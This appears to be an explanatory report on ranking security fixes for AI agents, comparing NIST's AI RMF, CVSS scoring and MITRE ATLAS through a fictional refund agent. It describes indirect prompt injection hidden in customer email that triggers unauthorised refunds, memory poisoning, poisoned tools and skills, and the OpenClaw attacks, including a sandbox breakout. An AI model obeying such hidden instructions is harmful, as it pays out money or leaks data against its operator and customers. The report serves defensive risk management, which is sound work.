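# Using governance frameworks and adversary taxonomies to prioritise AI agent security fixes

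## What has to be ranked, and the tools for ranking it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out through tools such as email, databases or code execution. Organisations that run agents learn of more security problems than they can fix at once, so they must choose what to fix first. Practitioners disagree about how to choose. Some start from the amount and kind of risk the organisation has decided to accept, and others from the techniques attackers use, a severity score, or evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw. There is also a case for limiting what the agent can do before ranking anything.

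OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes open guidance on software security, acknowledges that industry, standards bodies and academics have not agreed on a definition of agentic AI. Its working definition requires a system to set and pursue goals autonomously, reason about its environment, and act through tools and memory. The security problem begins as soon as a model's output can trigger a tool, even if the system does not meet that definition.

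### How text becomes an action

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might receive an email from a customer saying that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the model puts the email in the model's input, along with the shop's refund policy and a list of available tools. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a request to look up the customer's order, the software runs it and adds the result to the input. The model may then call the payment system to refund £30, and after that write a reply to the customer. The refund is issued because of the model's output, without an employee entering it, and that output depends on everything in the input, including the customer's email.

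Now suppose the email also contains an instruction to refund £900, in white type on a white background. The model receives both this instruction and the shop's policy as text, and nothing in the format reliably separates material to read from instructions to follow. If the model follows the instruction, the software makes the payment. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the agent reads, as it does here. OWASP also describes instructions hidden from users in a tool's description that lead an agent to send out sensitive files, such as the keys for logging in to servers.

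Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a familiar attack in which someone enters text that a database then runs as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, argues that prompt injection differs because it exploits the intended function of a language model, and that a complete fix is unlikely. On this view, defenders can offer only statistical assurance, with wide uncertainty. The article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements, but the difference matters when listing fixes. A team can close the item for a faulty library by upgrading it, but the item for prompt injection may stay open even after the team has made attacks less likely to succeed or less valuable to the attacker.

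### Weakness, vulnerability, threat and risk

Four words that people often use interchangeably describe different parts of the refund example. A weakness is anything in a design, a piece of code or a way of working that could lead to harm, such as mixing instructions and customer text in one input. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that somebody can exploit. This shop's agent has one because it follows hidden instructions. The threat is the person or event that could do the harm, here a fraudster with an email account. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its size for the organisation. A shop with no cap on automatic refunds may have the same vulnerability and face the same fraudsters as a shop that caps them at £20, but its risk is far greater.

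The boundary between weakness and vulnerability is not always sharp. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) applies a test from the CVE Program, which keeps the public list of known vulnerabilities. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, something should count as a vulnerability only if it affects confidentiality (who can see information), integrity (whether information is trustworthy) or availability (whether the system works). Missing logs can meet this test, even though they don't let an attacker in. FIRST, the US-based non-profit that maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives an example in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). One of a system's several administrators opens a back door for an attacker. Without logs, nobody can tell which administrator did it, and each can deny it. FIRST classes this as a loss of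 integrity.

Security teams therefore need a broader term, "finding", for the items on their list. A finding is one reported security problem in one system, whether or not it has a public identifier.

### Why fixes need an order

The best recent figures come from conventional software, where organisations fail to fully fix most of the flaws they most urgently need to. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the vulnerabilities in KEV, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of KEV flaws facing an organisation rose from 11 to 16. Help Net Security's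 *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the deterioration on this growth in volume. Abbasi (2026) takes the same view in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys, the security company that supplied more than a billion of the underlying records, and says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

Estimates of how much of the wider backlog organisations fix vary widely between sources. Detectify, a company that scans internet-facing systems, analysed 1,293 of its customers. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that UK customers had closed 18.6% of all critical and high-severity findings raised over the lifetime of their accounts, US customers 20.7% and Nordic customers 31.9%. Public bodies resolved 8.3% of such findings within 90 days of detection, and consumer goods companies 46.2%. These figures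 cover only the internet-facing systems of one vendor's customers. An earlier study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, estimated that a typical organisation of any size could fix about one vulnerability in ten.

Zorz points out that a team may deliberately leave a flaw with a severe rating open because the affected system has little value, sits behind other protections, or is due for retirement. Leaving a flaw open can be reasonable, but someone should decide to do it. Detectify uses the term "risk tolerance drift" for what happens when nobody decides and flaws stay open so long that everyone comes to treat them as accepted.

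Organisations do not seem to prioritise very sharply at present. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws with known exploitation and 107 days for the rest, a difference of less than three weeks. (Moody's, the credit rating agency, used different data from Verizon's, which may explain why its median is twice as long.) Delay is also risky. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, which was a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

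The workload is still growing because AI tools now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Poireault notes that Microsoft set a new record for the number of security updates in three consecutive monthly releases during 2026. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), attributes the closure of vulnerability-reporting programmes, including the one run by the software project cURL, to the resulting backlog.

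### Four kinds of tool

Security teams have four kinds of tool for choosing an order, and each addresses a different question.

Governance frameworks provide guidance on who is responsible for risk, how much risk the organisation will accept, and how to assess and treat it. The main example for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US standards agency.

Adversary taxonomies catalogue attackers' goals and methods so that defenders can compare incidents and defences. ATLAS, a taxonomy from the non-profit MITRE, covers attacks on AI systems.

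Scores measure how bad a finding is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the most widely used. OWASP's AIVSS raises a CVSS score according to the agent's capabilities.

Decision rules turn what a team knows about a finding into an action to take now. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree that outputs an action instead of a number. Teams can also write rules based on the KEV catalogue or on EPSS, a forecast of exploitation over the next 30 days.

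### CVE identifiers and the CVSS base score

A CVE is the public identifier for a known vulnerability in a product. It lets vendors, scanner makers and customers refer to the same flaw, but it does not indicate how serious the flaw is. Most organisations use the CVSS score that accompanies the CVE record to judge severity.

CVSS rates technical severity from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, asks an analyst to set eleven base metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is:

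- where the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physically at the machine
- whether the attacker must defeat built-in defences
- whether the attack needs particular conditions, such as winning a race between two processes
- what privileges the attacker must already hold
- whether another person has to take part, and how actively.

The other six describe the damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, meaning anything beyond it that is also harmed. A flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker delete files on the host computer affects both. By contrast, a database that serves only one smart speaker counts as part of the speaker.

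Agents make this boundary hard to draw because their purpose is to act on other systems. When the refund agent follows a fraudster's email, the flaw is in the agent but the money leaves through the payment system. One careful analyst could record that as damage to a subsequent system. However, the FIRST user guide also says that there is no subsequent-system impact where an application already has a valid path across the boundary to shared resources. The shop gave the refund agent such a path, so another careful analyst could record no subsequent-system impact and reach a different score.

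The score comes from ranked expert opinion. The base and optional metrics together allow about 15 million combinations. FIRST grouped these into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and ordered them with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. It then divided the order into four bands and spread the available scores across each one. Critical scores start at 9.0, high scores at 7.0 and medium scores at 4.0, and anything below that but above zero is low. FIRST set the boundaries between bands by averaging the choices of five members of a working group of more than thirty. Because the scores reflect a ranking, an 8 is worse than a 4 but not measurably twice as bad.

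The base score describes the flaw under reasonable worst-case assumptions and leaves out where the software runs and who is attacking it. FIRST leaves those to the organisation using the product, which can add threat metrics (whether exploit code exists or attacks have occurred) and environmental metrics (how important the system is and what protects it). CVSS-B denotes a score from base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE denotes one that includes all three groups. If nobody fills in the threat metric, the calculation assumes the flaw is already under attack, so threat information can only lower a score. Environmental information can raise or lower it, sometimes only slightly. In one FIRST example, putting a vulnerable database on a network with no internet access reduces the score from 5.1 to 4.9.

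Most published CVSS scores are base scores, the only kind the NVD provides. The NVD states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving details, the NVD assumes the worst case and rates it 10.0.

The same software library ends up in many products, so an analyst scoring the library alone has to assume that some product will expose it to hostile input and run it with high privileges. Each product then needs its own assessment, and a product that never calls the faulty function should score 0.

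### Five findings to put in order

This example and its scores are invented. An organisation runs two agents. The refund agent reads customer email, issues refunds without human approval and keeps a long-term memory of notes that are added to its input in later conversations. The document assistant answers staff questions from company files. It has read-only access and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the software inside can reach. The security team has five findings and cannot fix them all this month.

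| Finding | Agent | Problem | CVSS base score | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Document assistant | A flaw in a library lets an attacker run code | 9.3 (critical) | Exploit code is public |
| B | Document assistant | A flaw in the connector to the file store lets an attacker read files | 7.1 (high) | Attackers are using it in the wild |
| C | Refund agent | The agent follows instructions hidden in email | 6.9 (medium) | Testers have demonstrated an exploit |
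| D | Refund agent | An attacker can plant false entries in the agent's memory | 5.8 (medium) | Testers have demonstrated an exploit |
| E | Refund agent | Nothing logs the agent's tool calls | 5.3 (medium) | No known exploit |

Findings A and B are flaws in products that other organisations also use, and both have CVEs. The other three come from the way this organisation built its refund agent. They have no CVEs, and the organisation's own analysts scored them.

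By CVSS base score the order is A, B, C, D, E. What would a team overlook if it worked straight down that list?

It would not account for the difference between the two agents. Finding A's 9.3 is the library's published score, which assumes the worst case, but here the library runs in a sandboxed, read-only assistant. If the assistant calls the faulty function, an attacker gains control of an agent that can do little, provided the sandbox holds. Finding C affects an agent that pays out money without anyone checking.

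The team would also ignore the last column. Attackers are already using B, while A has public exploit code but no reported attacks, and neither fact affects a base score. The small gap between B and C may also matter a lot, because many organisations set deadlines by severity band. A rule that all high and critical findings need a fix within 30 days would cover B at 7.1 but not C at 6.9.

The refund agent's problems also interact. An attacker could use C to reach D by sending an email whose hidden text puts a false refund rule into the agent's memory, where it keeps affecting payments long after somebody deletes the email. FIRST's guidance lets analysts score such a chain by combining the easiest route in with the worst damage at the end, but this is not a formal metric, and somebody has to spot the chain first. Finding E is last on the list and gives an attacker no way in, but until it is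 fixed, the organisation has little means of knowing whether anyone has already exploited C or D.

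## Start from the organisation: governance frameworks

A severity score describes a flaw, but the harm falls on a particular organisation and the people who deal with that organisation. Supporters of governance frameworks would therefore start with the organisation: what its agents do, what it could lose, and how much loss it has decided to accept.

### Why the organisation's stakes should decide

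The same vulnerability is a far greater risk to a shop with no cap on automatic refunds than to one with a low cap. Ranking it correctly for each shop therefore requires knowing about the shop as well as the flaw.

A security analyst can establish that an attack works, but usually has no authority to decide alone what the shop should do about it. The shop could spend two weeks of developers' time on a fix, slow down its refunds, or accept some fraud, and that choice affects its money and its customers. If nobody makes the choice, the result is the risk tolerance drift that Detectify describes.

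This argument is stronger for agents. If Cheah is right that a complete fix for prompt injection is unlikely, any organisation whose agent reads outside text will keep some of the risk whatever its developers do, and someone will have to decide how much to accept.

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, stating in *Framing Risk* (2023) that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It also warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely, because unrealistic expectations can lead an organisation to waste scarce resources.

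### The four functions, applied to the refund agent

The AI RMF is voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. NIST divides its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into numbered subcategories, each describing an outcome to achieve. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), these are not a checklist. An organisation with governance in place can take the other functions in any order, though NIST expects most to begin with Map. Only some subcategories affect the order of fixes. The refund agent is an example of how they do so, and all its figures are fictional.

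Under the Govern function, an organisation sets out who makes decisions about AI risk. GOVERN 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. The refund agent therefore gets an inventory entry that lists its model, its mailbox and its access to the payment system, and names the head of customer service as its owner. Under GOVERN 1.3, the organisation uses its risk tolerance "to determine the needed level of risk management activities". It might test the refund agent every month and the document assistant once a year. This choice affects which findings there are to rank, because testers will usually find more problems in an agent they examine more closely.

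In Map, the owner describes the agent's use, the organisation's risk tolerance and the likely harm. MAP 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The owner writes that the agent may refund orders from the past 90 days, and that the organisation will tolerate up to £2,000 a month in wrongly paid refunds but no disclosure of one customer's details to another. Under MAP 5.1, the owner estimates the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", for which NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The owner records two harms. Fraudsters could obtain payments averaging perhaps £400 each, and false entries in the agent's memory could lead it to refuse genuine customers. The second may cost the shop very little, but it belongs in the entry because NIST counts harm to individuals and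 society as well as to the organisation.

Measure supplies the test results. Under MEASURE 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the system's "security and resilience". Testers send the refund agent 200 emails containing hidden instructions, and it pays out on 30 of them, or 15%. At £400 a payment, each malicious email costs the shop £60 on average, so the £2,000 tolerance would cover 33 of them a month. MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, includes showing that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. MEASURE 2.7 has no equivalent requirement for security, so the owner has to make this comparison unprompted. The testers could also attach a severity score, such as one from AIVSS.

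In MEASURE 1.1, NIST advises organisations to measure the most significant risks first, so they need a rough ranking before they have the results that would support one. It also advises them to document any risk they will not or cannot measure.

Teams rank risks under the Manage function. In the official text of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, MANAGE 1.2 says that treatment of risks is "prioritized based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Because resources count, a team can reasonably make a quick fix before a more valuable one that would take months. NIST's *Manage*, a page of the online playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, replaces "and" with "or" before "available resources". Read literally, that version would let a team rank by likelihood alone.

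MANAGE 1.3 lists four responses to a high-priority risk: "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". For finding C, the hidden instructions in email, the owner could mitigate the risk by limiting payments, transfer it by insuring against fraud, avoid it by removing the payment tool, or accept it. The owner gives developers 14 days to cap automatic refunds at £50 and send anything larger to an employee. A genuine £30 refund for a broken kettle still goes through at once. If the agent still falls for 15% of malicious emails, the average loss from each drops from £60 to £7.50, and attackers would need to send 267 a month to exceed the tolerance.

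They might do that, since sending email costs almost nothing. MANAGE 1.4 therefore matters as much as the fix. Under it, the organisation documents the remaining risk to end users and anyone who acquires the system. NIST defines this risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". In its playbook, NIST suggests marking which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or only slightly reduced. The entry for finding C would record that attackers can still obtain small refunds, that the head of customer service accepted this risk, and when the decision comes up for review.

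MANAGE 2.4 covers cases where treatment fails or comes too late. It calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST says this may be necessary when, for example, a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance or a fix is beyond its capacity. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, deals with agents that act without authorisation and also includes shutdown. This option gives a team with too many findings an alternative to fixing everything on time. If developers can't deliver the cap in 14 days, the owner can switch off the payment tool and have employees issue refunds until the cap is ready.

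These subcategories come from version 1.0 of the framework, published in January 2023. NIST is revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but has not yet released a new version. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) page notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of the subcategories that bear on ranking mentions these subjects, but NIST may change other things too.

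### NIST's attempt at a general ranking

The AI RMF leaves the ranking to each organisation. NIST has also tried to provide a ranking in the Cyber AI Profile, and the difficulties it had are the best available evidence on whether general guidance can provide one.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk. It lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The preliminary draft of the profile, published in December 2025, gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each of three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

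Priority 1, "High", meant that organisations should typically address the outcome immediately, given the resources they had. Priority 2, "Moderate", came next. Priority 3, "Foundational", covered outcomes that were generally important but might be less urgent. NIST added that foundational did not mean low priority. The label is confusing for the bottom of a scale, because "foundational" suggests work that should come first.

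Even a clearer scale would not have ranked the five findings directly, because the priorities applied to outcomes and a team would first have to match each finding to one. Finding E, the missing log of tool calls, would come under logging. But logging would have the same priority for the refund agent, which pays out money, as for the document assistant, which only reads.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft as a whole. In April 2026 it circulated NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) ahead of a public working session, and set out four options:

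- keep three levels, with better definitions
- add a fourth level for things that organisations should do before anything else
- replace the priorities with an indicator of how far AI changes ordinary security practice
- remove the priorities and keep the explanatory material.

NIST preferred the last of these, mainly because the profile's audience is too broad. Priorities differ between healthcare, retail and critical infrastructure, and between organisations with mature security programmes and those just starting. Many organisations also use more than one profile. If two profiles rank the same outcome differently, each organisation has to resolve the conflict itself, and organisations in the same sector may lose the common language that profiles are meant to provide. NIST also pointed out that AI changes so quickly that any list of priorities would become outdated.

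Another of its reasons was that security teams use NIST documents to justify budget requests. If the profile put an outcome at priority 3, an organisation that badly needed that outcome could find its request harder to defend. Better definitions would not fully answer this practical objection, since something always has to be at the bottom of a ranking.

The other reasons are less decisive. The draft already let organisations raise or lower a priority to suit their circumstances, so differences between sectors could justify treating the numbers as defaults as well as they could justify deleting them. NIST reported that commenters mainly asked for different terms, an extra level, clearer definitions and an explanation of the method, which are requests for a better ranking. The essay has no evidence on how organisations actually used the priorities, or whether they led anyone to fix the wrong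 thing.

Removing them would also have a drawback. Megas and colleagues described profiles of this kind as a way to prioritise outcomes in a specific context, and promised "prioritized cybersecurity guidelines". A hospital with its own risk department can work out its priorities from the explanatory material. A small company may have nobody to do this, and even a crude default order would give it somewhere to start.

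What NIST will do is still unknown, because it has not published the next draft. NIST (2025) planned an initial public draft after the preliminary one, followed by a final version. In mid-November 2026 its project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page now has the title NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The White House ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*

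Narrower guidance may be better for prioritisation. NIST says that prioritisation can work well in profiles written for a single sector, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has tried something similar. Its framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI includes illustrative risk tiers for AI systems and agents (OCC, 2026). Banks share many of the same laws, customers and ways of losing money, so a common scale makes more sense for them than for everyone who uses AI. The tiers still rank whole systems, though, so a bank with ten findings in one high-risk agent would need another way to order them.

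### Control overlays and ISO/IEC 42001

Two other kinds of governance guidance are common in this field. Both help an organisation decide what to have in place but leave most of the ranking to it.

NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) build on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting an account's privileges or recording events. An overlay is a selection of the controls that matter for one type of system, adapted to that system. NIST proposed separate overlays for organisations that use a single agent and those that use several together. Megas and colleagues, writing while the series was in development, said it would help organisations customise and prioritise the most critical controls. Selecting controls is a form of ranking, and a more concrete one than the AI RMF offers. But the refund agent and the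 document assistant are both single agents, so they would start from the same overlay. The organisation would then have to adjust it because only one of them can spend money.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and regular review. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, which they can't do with the AI RMF. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, assesses its AI systems against them and ranks the resulting risks for treatment. A certificate is therefore evidence that a ranking process exists, but it doesn't show a customer where finding C was ranked.

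### A ranking without a formula

Researchers proposed a scoring system called CORTEX in 2025, arguing that the AI RMF gives no method for quantifying risk. CORTEX multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the setting in which the AI runs.

The objection describes the framework correctly. An organisation documents likelihood and magnitude under MAP 5.1 and ranks findings by them under MANAGE 1.2, but NIST does not specify how to estimate or combine them, so two careful teams could follow every subcategory and rank the same findings in opposite orders.

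NIST's defence is that AI risk cannot be measured well enough to support a general formula. It points to a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and warns that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. It adds that failing to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low. NIST leaves each organisation to decide the order in which it closes its gaps, based on its own needs and processes.

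The refund agent shows why this dispute matters. Before the cap, each malicious email costs the shop £60 on average. If fraudsters send 20 a month, the expected loss is £1,200, which is within the £2,000 tolerance, and the owner could reasonably accept the risk. If they send 100, the expected loss is £6,000 and the owner has to act. The AI RMF does not help the owner choose between 20 and 100. A formula would not help much either, because somebody would still have to estimate the number of emails to put into it.

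With a formula, people have to write the number down, where others can challenge it. The owner can also work backwards from the tolerance, which runs out at the 34th malicious email of the month, and judge whether that many is plausible without forecasting the exact figure. For a public mailbox, it plainly is. Organisations can do this arithmetic within the AI RMF, and NIST's reluctance to prescribe one formula for everybody is no reason not to have their own.

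In October 2026, NIST went further towards quantifying risk in a draft revision of its technology risk guidance, which covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), organisations should be able to quantify these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The method relies on risk registers, which are running lists of risks and what the organisation is doing about them. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, describes how registers kept by individual parts of an organisation feed into a risk profile for the whole. The head of customer service would then have to defend the £2,000 figure to people who also budget for stolen stock and late deliveries.

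A harder problem is that the organisation sets the tolerance while other people may suffer the harm. If finding D leads the agent to turn away genuine customers, the shop keeps their money. An organisation could also raise its tolerance until its backlog looked acceptable. As safeguards, NIST expects executives to take responsibility and organisations to document the risks they leave untreated. Some organisations add a governance board or a check before release. But the AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST concedes that using it will not by itself create the right incentives. Legal limits should override the organisation's preference, and in its playbook NIST tells organisations to prioritise risks that involve legal liability, physical safety or harm to individuals.

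### The order for the five findings

To rank the findings this way, the team also needs to know how sensitive the files that the document assistant can read are. Suppose they are product manuals and staff policies, and the organisation would rather keep them private but could tolerate a leak.

| Order | Finding | Why it goes here | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: the refund agent follows instructions hidden in email | 34 malicious emails a month would take losses over the tolerance | Cap automatic refunds at £50 within 14 days |
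| 2 | D: an attacker can plant false entries in the refund agent's memory | One entry can affect many later refunds, including those of genuine customers | Require an employee to approve new entries within 21 days |
| 3 | E: nothing logs the refund agent's tool calls | The owner cannot trace a wrong payment to its cause | Add logging within 30 days |
| 4 | B: attackers can read files through the document assistant's connector | Attacks are likely, but the files are not sensitive | Install the vendor's fix in the next monthly update |
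| 5 | A: attackers can run code through a library in the document assistant | The sandbox and read-only access limit the damage, and nobody has reported attacks | Accept until the next quarterly update |

All three of the refund agent's findings rank above the document assistant's two, although the document assistant's have the highest CVSS base scores. The order within the refund agent's group is less certain. Logging (E) might take a developer two days, and MANAGE 1.2 takes resources into account, so the owner could reasonably do it first. A's rank depends on the sandbox, so the organisation should test the sandbox before it accepts the risk.

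Finding B's rank is the most likely to be wrong. Attackers are already using the flaw, and it ranks fourth only because of what the owner believes is in the file store. If someone had saved a payroll spreadsheet there, B would rank first.

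## Start from the attacker: technique taxonomies

Ranking fixes with a governance framework requires estimating what attackers will do, and the person who owns the risk often lacks the knowledge to do this well. The head of customer service, for example, knows what a wrong refund costs but may not know that a hidden instruction in an email can also alter the agent's memory. Supporters of adversary taxonomies therefore start with attackers' methods and how those methods fit together.

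### Why attack paths should decide

A fraudster who wants money from the refund agent must put text where the agent will read it, get the model to follow that text, and then have the agent call the payment system. If the shop reliably blocks any one of these steps, the fraud fails. A fix can therefore be judged by the attack paths it breaks. A modest fix at a choke point, meaning a technique that many paths share, may do more good than repairing a severe flaw that no attack path uses.

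Scores for single findings do not show this. For example, the base scores for findings C and D do not reflect the chain that leads from hidden instructions in an email to false entries in the agent's memory. Analysts can score that chain only after somebody has noticed it, and drawing the paths is a systematic way to notice it.

Methods also outlast individual flaws. After a vendor patches a flaw in one product, attackers can try the same method on another. A defence against the method may also cover flaws that nobody has reported yet. This matters more for agents because findings such as C and D have no CVEs, so a technique identifier may be the only public label that connects the shop's finding with an attack on somebody else.

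### The contents of ATLAS

ATLAS has four main kinds of record. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is how the attacker gets it, and some techniques have more specific versions, called sub-techniques. Case studies break attacks into steps and label each step with a technique. Mitigations are defences, and MITRE links them to the techniques they counter.

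MITRE publishes the whole *ATLAS* (2026) catalogue as a data file. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, and its newest entries date from 31 July 2026. Fourteen of the tactics correspond to those in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. They include Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Persistence (keeping a foothold), Exfiltration (getting data out) and Impact. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

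Identifiers show how techniques nest. AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, and AML.T0051.001 is its indirect form.

The catalogue is growing quickly. At the end of September 2025, it had 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques for November, and MITRE (2026) listed 101 in the May 2026 release. Those totals exclude sub-techniques, of which the July release has at least 66. ATT&CK is larger still, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its section on business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

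Much of the new material in ATLAS comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. MITRE also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. The project has written scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. It plans to publish them, which would let a team check whether a technique works on its own system before ranking it.

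NIST's draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is meant to give people who write standards and guides a common language. ATLAS is easier to turn into an attack path, because its tactics follow the stages of an attack and its case studies show real sequences of attacker actions.

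### Filtering a long list

Nobody can check more than a hundred techniques against every finding, so MITRE provides two fields that shorten the list. The maturity field records how strong the evidence for a technique is. MITRE defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique works in a research or academic setting
- Demonstrated: it works in a staged attack by testers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system
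- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The platform field shows what kind of system a technique applies to: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI or Enterprise (ordinary business systems). A technique can have several platform labels.

The July release has 143 techniques and sub-techniques, numbered up to AML.T0090. Filtering for the Agentic AI label still leaves 96, because methods that work on AI models in general, such as poisoning their training data, also work on the models inside agents. Keeping only the Realized entries cuts the list to 33.

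A stricter filter, which keeps only entries whose sole label is Agentic AI, leaves 15, three of which are Realized. In the first, the attacker compromises a tool that agents use before it reaches the victim. In the second, the victim's agent calls a poisoned tool. In the third, the attacker sends data out through the agent's own tools. As evidence of the first, MITRE cites a case in which attackers stole users' private data through a poisoned MCP server (a program that connects agents to outside tools).

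Cunningham and Dotter present the maturity filter as a way to prioritise, but it is safer to use it to sort the list than to shorten it. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning are both only Demonstrated, so a team that looked only at Realized techniques would drop findings C and D. The platform filter can also miss relevant techniques. Drive-by Compromise has only the Enterprise label, although MITRE's description includes an agent that picks up hostile instructions while fetching a web page.

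### What MITRE has added for agents

MITRE added 15 agent-related techniques and sub-techniques in its autumn 2025 update, working with the security company Zenity. Several cover finding out which tools an agent has, what data it can reach, and which events, such as an incoming email, trigger it. Others change the agent's behaviour for longer than one exchange by altering its memory, a conversation thread or its configuration files. The rest exploit the agent's access, for example by collecting data through its tools or taking the passwords and keys stored in its settings.

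A new tactic, Lateral Movement, followed in October 2025. It covers attackers moving from one system to another. MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

The 2026 entries deal more with what surrounds the agent. They include poisoned tools, and instructions that make an agent run up its owner's bills with needless work. One sub-technique added in July covers tampering with the templates packaged with a model, which can insert hidden instructions into later requests without changing the model.

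Few of these techniques need a software bug. The attacker mostly uses functions the agent is supposed to have, so a list of CVEs covers only some of an agent's security problems.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE tried this approach on a real product in February 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and contact through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In a report dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) mapped four attacks on it to ATLAS:

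- **25 January.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials from the configuration file and, by typing into the chat, gain full control of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent ran.
- **26 January.** Researchers published an add-on, which OpenClaw calls a skill, with a malicious prompt hidden inside it. They exploited flaws in an API to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
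- **1 February.** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, break out of its sandbox and take over the computer. This flaw has a CVE.
- **3 February.** The security company HiddenLayer used instructions hidden in a web page to make the agent run a tool. The attack then planted lasting instructions, through which an attacker could send further commands.

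A team that ranked only CVEs would miss the first attack. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, which reproduces the ATLAS case study, breaks the attack into ten steps using ten techniques and links it to no CVE.

MITRE's analysts drew the four attacks as a single graph and looked for techniques that recurred. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports three choke points that adversaries rely on: prompt injection (direct and indirect), invoking the agent's tools, and modifying the agent's configuration. MITRE reasons that the most frequent techniques point to the most likely vulnerabilities, and it uses maturity as a stand-in for the likelihood of a real attack.

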